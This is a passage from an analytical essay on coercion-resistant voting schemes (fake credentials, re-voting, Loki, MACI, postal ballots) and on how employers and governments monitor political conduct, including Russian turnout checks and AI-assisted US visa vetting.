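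Of the 120 people who learned about fake credentials, 96 per cent understood what they were for, and 53 per cent said they would create some in a real election. Among all 150 participants, 83 per cent created their credentials and voted with the right one without help. Some participants mishandled the paper, for example by tearing off the receipt too early or pulling it all the way out of the envelope.

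The most worrying errors came from the 92 people who made at least one fake credential. Nine of them (10 per cent) failed to vote with the real one when asked to. One had thrown it away. The other eight had marked their envelopes properly, and the researchers couldn't say why they chose the wrong credential. A few may have treated the researcher as a coercer and voted with a fake on purpose.

In a real election these voters could not notice the mistake when they voted, because any warning to the voter would also alert the coercer. If half of all online voters made fakes and a tenth of those used the wrong one, about 5 per cent would lose their votes. These mistakes probably hurt both sides about equally, whereas coercion favours whoever can coerce. But 5 per cent is a lot of votes to lose if few people are under pressure. The study took about half an hour, so it did not test whether people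 would remember their markings two years later.

Of the people who saw the warning video, 47 per cent told the researcher that something was wrong with the cheating kiosk, compared with 10 per cent of those who did not see it. Even 10 per cent may be enough to expose cheating on a large scale. If voters notice independently, the chance that none of 50 unwarned voters would complain is about half of one per cent. Nobody complained to the researcher about an honest kiosk, although some people who used one said in the survey that something had seemed odd.

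Only 59 per cent were willing to lock their devices away before entering the booth, which is a serious problem for a design that cannot work if people film inside it. Officials could make the locker compulsory, but online voting is supposed to be convenient, and some voters would presumably stay away.

Twenty-six per cent of participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote buying. The question included acquaintances, so the share who had experienced it themselves must be lower. Family members were the most common source, at 15 per cent, and several participants described a spouse dictating votes. Some also realised that they could sell their fake credentials. A seller can print one in seconds, take the money and still vote, so a buyer should expect most credentials offered for sale to be worthless unless the seller can supply a video from the booth.

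### Voting again

Re-voting is simpler for voters, because they don't have to hide or remember a second key. A voter pressured into casting a ballot can cast another later, and only the last one counts. Estonia has offered online voting since 2005, and Merino, Colombo and colleagues describe it as the only country that relies on re-voting to resist coercion. Since 2021, Estonians have also been able to replace an online vote with a paper one on election day.

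Re-voting protects a voter only if they have a private moment to vote after the coercer last checks on them. A coercer can prevent this by ordering the voter to vote just before the deadline, or by taking their identity card until the election is over. Merino, Azhir and colleagues consider re-voting inadequate against relatives because someone in the same home can stay with the voter until voting closes or cast the final vote for them. Under the constant-monitoring test, the ballot for B is the last one, so it counts and the coercer gains two votes.

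A remote coercer can demand a recording that runs until the deadline. Machine review makes long recordings much cheaper to check. If 10,000 people vote at noon and film themselves until voting closes at 8 p.m., they produce 80,000 hours of video. Reviewing it would cost $1.2 million with clerks paid $15 an hour, or about $22,000 with software at the 28 cents an hour that Google's 2025 prices implied. But the coercer can avoid most of this cost by ordering everyone to vote at 7:55 and film the last five minutes. That leaves 833 hours, which clerks could watch for $12,500, though 10,000 ballots arriving in five minutes might attract attention.

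Ordinary re-voting also has to hide the fact that a voter voted twice, because a coercer can see the replacement if the system publishes a list of who has voted and when. Deniable re-voting schemes such as DeVoS conceal it. DeVoS divides the voting period into rounds, and a trusted party re-encrypts the existing ballot of everyone who didn't vote in a given round. Outsiders see a new ciphertext for every voter in each round, so they can't tell who has changed their vote. According to Qiao and colleagues, however, voters can still sell their votes under DeVoS because it is not receipt-free. DeVoS and VoteAgain, another deniable re-voting scheme, both need the voter to be free of the coercer at some point before voting ends.

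### Loki and the need for a secret agreed in advance

In 2024 Giustolisi and colleagues proposed Loki, a re-voting protocol meant to work even if the coercer is present at the last minute. Each voter has a public record of encrypted ballots, to which a trusted server adds ballots as noise. The voter remembers the positions of the ballots he or she cast freely, and every new ballot includes an encrypted list of those positions. If the list is right, the server accepts the ballot as free. If it is wrong, the server treats the ballot as coerced and places a re-encrypted copy of the last free ballot after it, so the free vote still counts.

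A coerced voter gives the coercer a false list. The voter can cast the free vote before or after the coercion, and nobody has to store a secret key, because the voter's history serves as the secret.

Qiao and colleagues found that this history is too easy to guess. In Estonia's 2021 local election, which had the most re-voting of the five elections they examined, only 4.5 per cent of online voters voted more than once. If the server adds noise at the same rate, 84 per cent of voters have fewer than three ballots on record. If the record shows two ballots and the voter voted at most once, there are only three possible lists (the first ballot, the second, or neither). A coercer with time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80.5 per cent of the time, and one with time for a single ballot 26.8 per cent of the time.

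After a correct guess, the server's record of free ballots differs from the voter's. To vote again, the voter would have to guess which ballots the coercer had cast, and the coercer can make that harder by casting more. Loki would therefore stay insecure even if the voter had a private moment at the end.

Loki also fails against an order to abstain. The server always adds at least one ballot, so a record with only one ballot must belong to someone who didn't vote. At the 2021 rates, a voter who abstained as ordered would have such a record 95 per cent of the time, and a voter who disobeyed practically never would. A coercer who punished everyone with a longer record would have a detection gap of about 0.95.

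Qiao and colleagues prove that a last-minute defence needs a secret agreed in advance. Suppose the voter and the authority share no secret before voting starts, and the last valid ballot counts. If a later ballot can easily replace an earlier one, the coercer votes last and replaces the voter's ballot. If it can't, the coercer votes first and the voter can't replace the coercer's ballot.

The monitoring test gives the same result without any guessing. A coercer who has watched the voter since before voting opened knows that the voter has cast no free ballots, so the correct list is empty. The coercer's ballot for B is then valid, and the margin moves by two.

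Qiao and colleagues' repaired version, CR-Loki, replaces the list with a random key that voter and server agree on at registration. The server also adds a ballot to every voter's record at every clock tick, so the record doesn't show whether the voter was active. Hourly ticks over a seven-day voting period add 168 ballots per voter, or 168 million for an electorate of one million. The server learns the keys, so voters have to trust it more than they would the authorities in the best version of the Juels scheme, but the count is much faster. A monitored voter can present a fake key, which keeps B from gaining a vote, but still needs an unwatched moment to vote for A.

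### Cancelling coerced votes, or counting them

Chaum et al. let the voter or a trusted helper cancel a ballot after it is cast, even if a coercer has all of the voter's keys. The person cancelling proves they know the key behind one of the ballots without revealing which one. The coercer can see that ballots were cancelled but can't tell whose.

The voter needs privacy only to talk with the helper, which can happen long before the election. The voter obeys every order during the monitored week, and the helper cancels the ballot for B. The coercer gains one vote instead of two, and the voter doesn't have to deceive anyone. The helper needs no special equipment beyond the keys, so a voter could choose a cousin abroad.

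The power to cancel also creates a risk, because a helper who changes sides can cancel a vote that the voter cast freely. A coercer who ordered someone to hand over the keys could presumably do the same, and so force abstention without watching the polls.

Caveat Coercitor (Grewal, Ryan, Bursuc and Ryan, 2013) publishes evidence of how much coercion took place instead of preventing it. If a coercer uses a voter's credential to vote for B, the voter uses the same credential to vote for A. Officials discard both conflicting ballots and publish the number of such conflicts, which the public can compare with the winning margin. With 500 conflicts and a margin of 50,000, the result stands, but with 40,000 conflicts and a margin of 10,000, there is a case for voting again.

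Publishing the number of conflicting ballots would have been useful in Moldova, where nobody knows how many votes the money changed. But voters must cast the conflicting ballot unseen, so the measure fails when monitoring is most effective. A voter watched all week casts no conflicting ballot, so the coerced vote counts and the published number stays at zero. Willing sellers don't cast conflicting ballots either. A party expecting to lose could also tell its supporters to vote twice for different candidates and then denounce the election as coerced, though it would lose those supporters' votes.

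### MACI and obfuscated programs

MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) is software that makes voting on a blockchain more private and more resistant to collusion. Members of a DAO register a public key and send encrypted votes that only a coordinator can read. They can also send an encrypted message that replaces their key, after which votes signed with the old one don't count. When voting ends, the coordinator publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is right.

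A member can show a buyer a vote for B but can't prove that no message has replaced the key. The coordinator knows whether one has, and could sell that information. The member also needs an unwatched moment to send the replacement. Under the test, the coercer sees every message leaving the member's device, so the member never gets that moment and the vote for B counts. A dark DAO's wallet can prevent the replacement even when nobody is watching, by not signing it.

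Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who proposed MACI, says that zero-knowledge proofs alone can't provide coercion resistance, according to bitbank's *Vitalik氏、ゼロ知識証明だけでは投票などのユースケースを実現できないと述べる*. To handle votes that somebody might otherwise be able to read, they have to be combined with a trusted third party, a computation shared among several parties, encryption that allows computing on hidden data, or trusted hardware.

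In an essay of 29 June 2026, Buterin discussed obfuscation, a technique that might one day replace the coordinator. It turns a program into an encrypted version that gives the same outputs while hiding how it works. An obfuscated counting program could contain the key that decrypts the votes and release only the total, so there would be no person to bribe. The program would also need to check that the set of ballots was final. Otherwise anyone could run it twice, with and without one member's ballot, and work out that member's vote from the difference.

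Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin called obfuscation "the most powerful primitive that has been conceived in cryptography" but conceded that a secure and usable version remains out of reach. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation Cryptography's Ultimate Challenge* adds that his essay explains why decades of research haven't solved the problem. Even a perfect version would remove only the need to trust the coordinator, since hiding the workings of the vote-counting program doesn't stop a coercer from watching a member vote.

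### Booths, postal ballots and the weakest option

The supervised paper booth fails the test as badly as re-voting if the voter wears a hidden camera. The camera films the ballot for B going into the box, and the margin shifts by two votes in the coercer's favor. But officials outside a booth can enforce a ban on recording. If they do so thoroughly, the coercer can't watch for a few minutes, which gives the voter enough time to vote for A. No online scheme can block the coercer's view this way at the moment of voting. The TRIP kiosk can block it only at registration, so if the coercer then watches the voter for the entire election, someone else has to cast the vote.

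Postal voting doesn't guarantee a private moment. A voter may find one, but a coercer in the same home can watch the voter mark the ballot and seal the envelope, and then post it. Participants in Boston seemed to recognise this. On a scale from −3 to 3, those who had learned about fake credentials rated their trust in hand-marked ballots at a polling station at 1.38 on average, online voting with the kiosk at 1.25, and postal voting at 0.72. These ratings also reflect worries about lost mail and fraud, so they are only a rough guide to fears about coercion.

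All of these defences face the problem Benaloh raised, that a coercer can insist on the voting method that is easiest to check. If the detection gap is 0.1 at a polling station and 1 for a postal ballot filled in in front of a broker, a voter who can request a postal ballot faces a gap of 1. Adding a coercion-resistant online system would leave that gap unchanged. Merino, Colombo and colleagues describe Votegral mainly as though it were the only way to vote, so its protection doesn't necessarily extend to a country that also offers postal ballots to everyone.

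If a paper vote on election day replaces any vote cast earlier, as in Estonia, a coercer who has supervised a postal or online vote must also keep the voter away from the polling station. This makes bulk coercion harder because it must continue until the polls close. But a coercer can easily watch the polling station in a small town, and could use facial recognition cameras in a large one. Under constant monitoring, the coercer could therefore forbid the visit and expect the voter to obey.

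### The case for imperfect protection

Given how many defences fail, designers may do better to concentrate on other goals. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* argues this for a polling-station scheme. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, and most of the cryptography described above would be hard to reconcile with that ruling. The scheme is therefore designed to produce results that people can check without trusting any software, and it protects voters only against simple demands such as "show me your receipt".

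The voting machine draws a random number with visible lottery balls before the voter chooses a candidate. After the voter chooses, it prints a receipt with a number beside every candidate. The voter's number appears beside the chosen candidate, and the others belong to earlier voters. After the election, officials publish every number with its vote, so voters can look up their own and anyone can count the total. Someone who sees only the receipt can't tell which number is the voter's.

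Drawing the number first makes it harder for the machine to cheat, but it lets a coercer order the voter to choose A if the number is even and B if it is odd. Suppose the number is odd but the voter chooses A. The receipt shows an odd number beside A. If the number beside B is even, neither row fits the order, and the coercer knows that the voter disobeyed. Decoy numbers are even about half the time, so the detection gap in this case is about 0.5. With $20 at stake, that is enough to sway a voter who values voting sincerely at up to $10, and the coercer needs only the receipt. Bingo Voting, an earlier scheme with similar receipts, avoids this by having the voter choose first, but a rigged machine can then detect when it is safe to cheat.

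The argument for accepting such weaknesses is that postal ballots and smartphones have already broken perfect coercion resistance, while wrong totals and public distrust threaten every voter. This is persuasive as far as the voting booth is concerned because, as Benaloh argued, it makes little sense to complicate voting to block a receipt when a video is easier to produce.

The argument is less persuasive about what happens when coercion becomes widespread. Returning to manual voting would stop a voting machine from leaking how people voted, but a voter can film a manual ballot just as easily. The argument is also strongest where coercion is rare. An election authority in a district where one employer dominates has more reason to accept complicated registration, a few lost votes and a compulsory locker.

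The table lists what a coercer gains against each defence by watching the voter from a week before voting until the count. Any registration or agreement with a helper is assumed to have taken place earlier, unobserved.

| Defence | Private moment the voter needs | Result under constant monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fake credentials (Juels and colleagues, Civitas) | Registration, and a moment to cast the real vote | The vote for B drops out, but the voter can't vote for A; coercer gains one vote |
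| TRIP kiosk, voter casts the real vote | A few minutes in the registration booth, and a moment to vote | Same; coercer gains one vote |
| TRIP kiosk, friend or proxy casts the real vote | Registration, and any contact with the friend | The vote for A counts; coercer gains nothing |
| Re-voting, including deniable schemes | A moment after the coerced vote and before the deadline | The vote for B counts; coercer gains two votes |
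| Loki | Any moment during the voting period | The coercer knows the voter's history, and the vote for B counts; two votes |
| CR-Loki | Registration, and any moment during the voting period | The vote for B drops out; one vote |
| Cancellation by a helper (Chaum et al.) | Contact with the helper | The helper cancels the vote for B; one vote |
| Caveat Coercitor | A moment to cast a conflicting ballot | The vote for B counts, with no evidence of coercion; two votes |
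| MACI, with or without obfuscation | A moment to replace the key | The vote for B counts; two votes |
| Supervised paper booth | A few minutes without a recording device | The vote for B counts if a camera gets in (two votes); nothing if officials keep it out |
| Postal ballot | Time alone with the ballot until it is in the post | The vote for B counts; two votes |

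## Loyalty pledges and other conduct outside the voting booth

In the early twentieth century, many American employers made new workers sign a pledge not to join a union. The Supreme Court upheld these "yellow-dog contracts" in 1917, and Congress stopped federal courts from enforcing them in 1932. Whether or not a court would enforce the pledge, an employer first had to find out who had broken it, and some paid informers to attend union meetings.

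Parties, governments, churches and families ask for similar promises, such as to attend a rally, boycott an election, pray every day or stay away from a particular person. No law keeps most of this conduct secret, so a worker who stayed away from a union meeting can offer their phone's location history as proof. The compliance condition, (q − f)L ≥ v, still applies, but v is now the value of breaking the promise to the person who made it.

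### Which promises monitoring can check

| Promise | What would show that someone kept it | How someone could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Attend a rally, a service or a polling station | Phone location, a scanned code or a photograph | A colleague carries the phone |
| Stay out of a union, a church or a friendship | A complete record of movements and contacts | Leave the phone at home |
| Pray at home, or not drink there | A recording made inside the home | Do it off camera |
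| Believe in the party | Nothing directly | Act like a believer |

Attendance is the easiest to verify because one good record settles it. Proving that someone never went to a meeting would take a complete record, but an enforcer doesn't need one. People who break a promise to stay away usually do so repeatedly, so monitoring that would be nearly useless against a single act can still deter them. Suppose a union meets every week, and each time a worker attends, the employer has a 2 per cent chance of finding out, perhaps from a tagged photograph. A worker who attends every meeting for a year has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.98⁵²). If the software also mistakes a stranger for a worker who stayed away once in every 1,000 weeks, it wrongly accuses about 5 per cent of the obedient workers each year. The detection gap is then 0.6, and a $10,000 job is enough to deter anyone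 who values membership at less than about $6,000 a year.

Private acts leave no trace unless someone installs a device that records them. Some churches already ask for this. *The Ungodly Surveillance of Anti-Porn 'Shameware' Apps* (Mehrotra, Wired, 2022) describes a student whose church leader asked him to install Covenant Eyes, an app that reports what its user looks at to a chosen "ally". The leader soon began sending him accusing emails. The app's maker uses AI to pick out suspicious screenshots, so no one has to look through all of them.

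### Monitored turnout in Russia

Russia has the best-documented recent record of employers and officials checking political promises outside the voting booth, usually promises to turn out. *Political Machines at Work*, by Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, reports surveys from around the 2011 parliamentary election showing that 24 per cent of employers engaged in some political activity at work and 25 per cent of employees reported pressure over turnout. Before the March 2012 presidential election, a large electronics factory in Ryazan declared election Sunday a working day and told its staff to get absentee ballots and vote at work. News outlets reported that workers who did not vote for Vladimir Putin risked dismissal.

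Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi also tested which kinds of pressure work. For *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout in Russia*, interviewers questioned 4,200 Russians after regional elections in October 2014 and varied who was asking people to vote and what they offered or threatened. People responded more to employers than to party activists or local officials. Threats against a whole workplace if too few of its staff voted worked much better than threats against individuals, which did only slightly better than offers of payment and worse than a request with no offer or threat.

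The compliance condition doesn't predict that result. One person's absence hardly changes a large factory's turnout, so a threat against everyone should give each worker little reason to vote. Perhaps people vote to protect their colleagues, or because they fear their colleagues would blame them. The experiment also measured how people said they would respond, and some may not want to admit to an interviewer that a threat would influence them.

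Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2018), in *Hitting Them With Carrots*, found a pattern that fits the condition better. Using survey experiments and citizens' reports of violations from 2011 and 2012, they concluded that intimidation can work without active monitoring where employers have a strong hold over their staff. Where the hold is weaker, employers may add monitoring, which is consistent with a smaller L needing a wider gap.

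The monitoring has since become more systematic. According to Meduza's *Voting as an ‘inter-corporate event’* (2020), managers in several regions prepared for that year's constitutional vote by loading staff lists into a website that gave each employee a QR code, which volunteers would scan at the polling station. Meduza also reports that registered managers, ministers and regional leaders could then get the phone numbers of everyone who had not voted.

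By the 2024 presidential election, workers had to check in by phone. They opened a link from a text message at the polling station, and the system registered them only if they were within 150 metres of the station, according to the election-monitoring group Golos (2024). RFE/RL's *Leaked Document Details How The Kremlin Manages Russia's Elections* reports that a gas-processing plant in Astrakhan gave such instructions to its 5,000 workers. State-linked bodies in Moscow also received lists of the employees who had voted online, according to information Golos gave The Moscow Times (2024).

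Before the parliamentary election of September 2026, school administrators in Khabarovsk entered their employees' phone numbers in a database called "We Are Together" without asking them. Each employee had to call a designated number after voting, and the system logged the call. A teachers' union coordinator, quoted in Meduza's *Russian officials entered public-sector employees’ data into an electronic database* (2026), said that staff also had to vote for one of two named politicians and send the principal a photograph of the ballot. Unlike the Ryazan factory, whose orders on headed paper leaked, officials gave these instructions only by word of mouth, so that they could call them "recommendations" if anyone complained.

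None of these reports mentions AI. Organisers can track whether 5,000 people turned up using text messages and a spreadsheet. The systems are also easy to fool, since a call or a location shows only where a phone was, and one colleague could carry several phones. That matters less if organisers need only a high turnout. Olga Sidelnikova, a former Moscow district official who published a leaked campaign plan for the region of Udmurtia, told RFE/RL that once officials have the turnout they can produce any result, because nobody independent is watching the count. The plan aimed to raise turnout there from a typical 55 per cent to 80 per cent.

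It is hard to say how many people the pressure swayed. *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (Russian Election Monitor, 2026) reports that Na Ravnykh, a legal aid project, counted 74 cases of coercion in 2026, and that an online map of violations listed about 217 cases of coercion and administrative abuse. Complaining is risky in Russia, so these complaints show which methods officials used but little about how often they used them. *Russia's Duma Elections and the Politics of War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports that official turnout was almost 60 per cent and that the ruling party, United Russia, took 349 of the 450 seats. Those figures include any fraud that took place, so they can't show how many people were swayed either.

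Pressure of this kind also reduces goodwill toward the ruling party somewhat. In a survey experiment after the 2016 parliamentary election, Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) found that Russians who learned of voter intimidation became less willing to support the ruling party's candidate. In later work based on surveys in eight lower- and middle-income countries, they and a colleague found that mobilising people at work can raise turnout but lose support among the wider public, who tend to think it improper.

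### Screening what people write

Governments can use monitoring to find opponents as well as to fill polling stations. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) compared changes in spending and arrests between Chinese counties that had installed digital surveillance systems and counties that had not yet done so. Surveillance increased public security spending and arrests of political activists, and reduced spending on public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it can't tell who opposes it, but finds it cheaper to arrest its opponents when it can identify them.

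The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, which would be false if officials had installed the systems first where they expected trouble. The systems also predate today's language models, so the study is evidence about surveillance in general.

The U.S. government screens foreigners for their political views. In *Expanding Screening and Vetting for FMJ Applicants* (2025), a cable that immigration lawyers transcribed and circulated, the State Department told consular officers to examine the entire online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa. Officers were to look for, among other things, hostility towards American culture, government or founding principles, and to consider whether applicants with a history of political activism would continue it in the United States. The Jakarta Post's *Trump administration tightens social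 media vetting for foreign students* (2025) quotes the same passages.

The cable assigns the vetting to the officer who interviews the applicant, bars managers from setting quotas, and does not mention AI. The government later extended the checks to skilled workers on H-1B visas. In August 2026, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) covered a leaked memo that added foreign journalists, and by October *US expands social media checks for visas* (IANS, 2026) reported the expansion as fact.

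The evidence of AI use is about foreigners already in the country. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the car workers' union and two other unions, cites a news report that the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. It also quotes a purchasing document in which the immigration enforcement agency justified buying analysis software for work that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". These are one side's allegations, although many rest on officials' statements and government documents. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* lists the case as ongoing.

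The unions say that members have deleted accounts, stayed away from organising events and given up leadership roles, and that some workers have decided not to join. If the unions are right, the fear of losing a visa has had much the same effect on these people as a yellow-dog contract, even though nobody asked them to sign a pledge.

Courts can limit some of this. *Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge paused a narrower policy, which let officers refuse visas to people who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. The judge considered the policy viewpoint discrimination. Such a ruling changes what officials may do openly, but a refused applicant may have trouble showing which post caused the refusal.

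### How well software reads opinions and sincerity

Language models are good at inferring facts about people from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as each person's location and income. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85 per cent of the time and within its top three guesses 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models probably do at least as well. These figures cover personal details, however, and opinions are harder to score. Sarcasm, quotation and changes of mind can all mislead a model, and there is often no record to check its answer against.

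Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when few people hold the view it is meant to detect. According to the unions' complaint, the government's systems could process the online activity of all 55 million visa holders. Suppose 1 per cent of them have posted something the government objects to, and the software catches 90 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 495,000 people correctly and 2.7 million by mistake, so about 85 per cent of the people it flagged would have posted nothing the government objects to.

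Such a system could still enforce compliance, because the detection gap is wide, at 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. Anyone who stops posting on the subject cuts their risk of being flagged from 90 per cent to 5. A model that reads posts creates this incentive because what someone writes changes as soon as they decide to obey, unlike the age and address that other models use to predict a vote. The people wrongly flagged are those who obeyed, and they may respond by avoiding neighbouring subjects too, or by writing nothing at all.

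Detecting whether a person means what they say is much harder. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Software has done better in small tests. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project, built an automated interviewer to judge travellers' honesty from their faces, and it was right about three-quarters of the time in a trial with 32 people. That sample is too small to show how it would perform on a large population, and volunteers who lie on request have nothing at stake.

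Faces are also poor evidence of whether someone has kept a pledge. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research and found that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and often scowl for other reasons. Kosinski (2021) reported that an algorithm shown the faces of one liberal and one conservative told them apart 72 per cent of the time. But the algorithm estimates a person's general political leaning, and a face doesn't change when its owner keeps or breaks a pledge.

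A test of sincerity would still flag mostly sincere people if few people were insincere. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a lie detector more accurate than most of the evidence supports. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail it. An employer testing for disloyalty would have the same problem unless many employees were disloyal.

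Even with better technology, people who are threatened can decide to attend a rally, but they can't decide to believe in the party. Punishing those who seem insincere mostly rewards good acting. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical and safety uses, but the ban does not protect people in other countries.

### When refusing to show the record counts against you

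People will often hand over the evidence themselves, so the enforcer need not collect it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why, using sellers who know how good their products are, and economists call the process unravelling. If a seller can prove quality but stays silent, buyers assume the worst. Sellers of the best goods therefore disclose their quality, which makes the silent sellers look worse and gives the next best a reason to disclose too.

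Suppose an employer wants staff to stay away from union meetings. Five workers have phone location logs that record the share of meeting nights they spent elsewhere: 100 per cent for Ana, 80 for Ben, 60 for Carla, 40 for Dev and 20 for Eva. The employer pays workers who share their logs a bonus of $1 for each percentage point. Workers who don't share their logs each get the average bonus that the unshared logs would have earned.

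| Workers who have shown nothing | Bonus for showing nothing | Who gains most by showing a log |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Eva | $60 | Ana, who gets $100 |
| Ben, Carla, Dev, Eva | $50 | Ben, who gets $80 |
| Carla, Dev, Eva | $40 | Carla, who gets $60 |
| Dev, Eva | $30 | Dev, who gets $40 |
| Eva | $20 | Nobody |

The employer never demands a log, and ends up knowing everything. Eva could refuse on principle, but the employer would draw the same conclusion.

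Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, applies the unraveling argument to personal data. As sensors and verified records make it easy to prove things about oneself, healthy people and careful drivers will offer the proof for a discount, and everyone else will come under pressure to follow. Peppet points out that privacy law built on consent does little about this, because everyone who discloses has consented.

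Unravelling stops when disclosure costs people more than they gain from it. If showing a log costs Dev $15, or a loss of dignity he values at $15, he keeps quiet because disclosing would gain him only $10. Eva keeps quiet too. Unravelling can also stop when some people really have no log to show. Suppose five more workers have the same range of conduct, but their phones keep no log. Ana, Ben and Carla still disclose, but Dev can now pass for someone without a log and collect about $51 instead of the $40 his log would earn him. The excuse of having no log therefore protects people only while enough others can use it honestly, and it protects them less as phones that keep records become universal.

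The process also stops if people can easily forge the record, because then Eva can show a perfect log too. It can also stop when a second audience is watching, since Ana might lose her friends in the union over a log that pleases her employer. Finally, the law can ban employers from asking for the record or using it. The ban has to also cover people who volunteer their records, as ballot secrecy does, because otherwise Ana can restart the process by offering hers.

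American visa officers ask applicants to make their social media accounts public and remind them that limited access "could be construed as an effort to evade or hide certain activity". If an account stays private, the officer must consider whether this reflects evasiveness. Local staff can help judge the credibility of applicants who seem to have no online presence, so lacking one is becoming a weaker excuse in visa screening too.

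### A booth for money

Secrecy that nobody can waive is possible outside elections. Ayres and Bulow (1998) proposed it for campaign contributions in *The Donation Booth*. Donors would pay into a blind trust, which would pass the money to the candidate without revealing the donor. Someone who gave nothing could claim to have given $10,000 as easily as a real donor could, so a sensible candidate would not sell favours on the strength of such a claim.

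A secret donation booth needs safeguards, because a donor could show a candidate a bank statement as proof of payment. Ackerman and Ayres (2002), in *Voting with Dollars*, would therefore let donors secretly take their money back within a few days, so a payment alone proves nothing. They would also have the trust release large sums gradually and irregularly, so that a candidate could not match a sudden jump in the account to a donor's claim. The campaign's total still limits how many claims can be true. If 20 people each claim to have given $10,000 and the campaign has received $50,000, at most five are telling the truth, so a claim has at most a one-in-four chance of being true on average.

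Constant monitoring weakens this booth much as it weakens re-voting. To confirm a donation, a candidate would have to watch the donor's accounts until the refund period ended, or take control of them. Few donors would accept this, but one who wants a favour has good reason to cooperate and could offer a continuous recording without being asked.

Two other objections are stronger. A rich supporter can skip the trust and pay for advertisements, which the candidate will see on television. And the public would no longer know who pays for campaigns, so journalists could not compare a politician's votes with a list of donors. Chile tried a similar system from 2003 until 2016, in which its electoral service passed on company donations without the donors' names. Critics complained that companies told the candidates about their donations, and the candidates believed them. Such claims are a real weakness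 in the system, because a donor who expects to deal with a politician for years may not be willing to risk their reputation by lying.

Protecting an act with the secrecy of a voting booth seems to require three things: a single official channel for the act, a way to count it without naming the person, and little public interest in knowing who acted. Votes on whether to form a union meet all three. American workers already have secret elections run by a federal agency, though a union can also win recognition by collecting signed cards, which shows organisers who has signed. Petitions could also meet them if officials checked that each signer was eligible and published only the number. Whistleblower tips come close, but the details of a tip often reveal who sent it.

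A voting booth can't shield friendship, worship or protest, because they happen among other people and in many places, and part of the point of a protest is to be seen. The available protection is a limit on what employers and governments may collect or act on, and a government that wants the information can exempt itself.

### What enforcement hides

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran (1995) coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure. Preference falsification limits what monitoring can achieve, since the better a pledge is enforced, the less keeping it reveals about a person's private views.

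In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 workers, 300 privately oppose the ruling party. When the party holds a rally without checking attendance, 600 of the 700 supporters go, as do 50 of the opponents. Of the 350 workers who stay home, 250 are opponents, so a guess that an absentee is an opponent would be right 71 per cent of the time. The next year the party checks everyone's phone and threatens their jobs, and all 1,000 attend. Attendance no longer distinguishes opponents from supporters, so the party can only estimate a 30 per cent chance that any particular worker is an opponent.

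This can leave a government badly exposed. Kuran's earlier article *Now Out of Never* (1991) describes a society of ten people, each of whom will openly oppose the government once a threshold share of the others do. If the thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent, the first person protests and nobody follows. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, that person joins, and the others follow one by one until nine of the ten are protesting. Private opinion has hardly changed, and no record of public conduct would have shown the difference beforehand. When a polling institute asked East Germans in 1990 whether they had expected the previous year's peaceful revolution, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

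Russian Election Monitor sees something similar in the 2026 campaign. The authorities registered Yabloko, a small liberal party that had won 1.34 per cent in 2021, apparently expecting it to stay marginal. As the only party on the federal ballot openly against the war, it quickly gained in web traffic, internet searches and polls, and the Supreme Court struck its list off the ballot on 10 August. This is an outside group's reading of the Kremlin's thinking, but it is consistent with Kuran, because years of monitoring turnout would have shown officials who voted but not whom those people would have preferred.

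The same episode also shows that this limit is only partial, because officials found out about Yabloko's support within weeks while people were still searching for its name online and answering pollsters. Xu's argument that rulers can use surveillance to identify their opponents depends on people revealing themselves in ways like these. People are more careful about what they say at work than about what they search for at night, and AI could piece together many such traces that people don't guard.

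Those traces are less informative when people know that someone is reading them. Monitoring deters only people who expect it, but it reveals the most about what people think when they don't expect it. A government could try to both deter people and learn what they think by checking attendance openly and reading private messages in secret. But each time someone is arrested over a private message, other people become more careful with theirs. The unions' complaint describes members erasing old posts and making their accounts private, so anyone reading those accounts later would learn less about the members.
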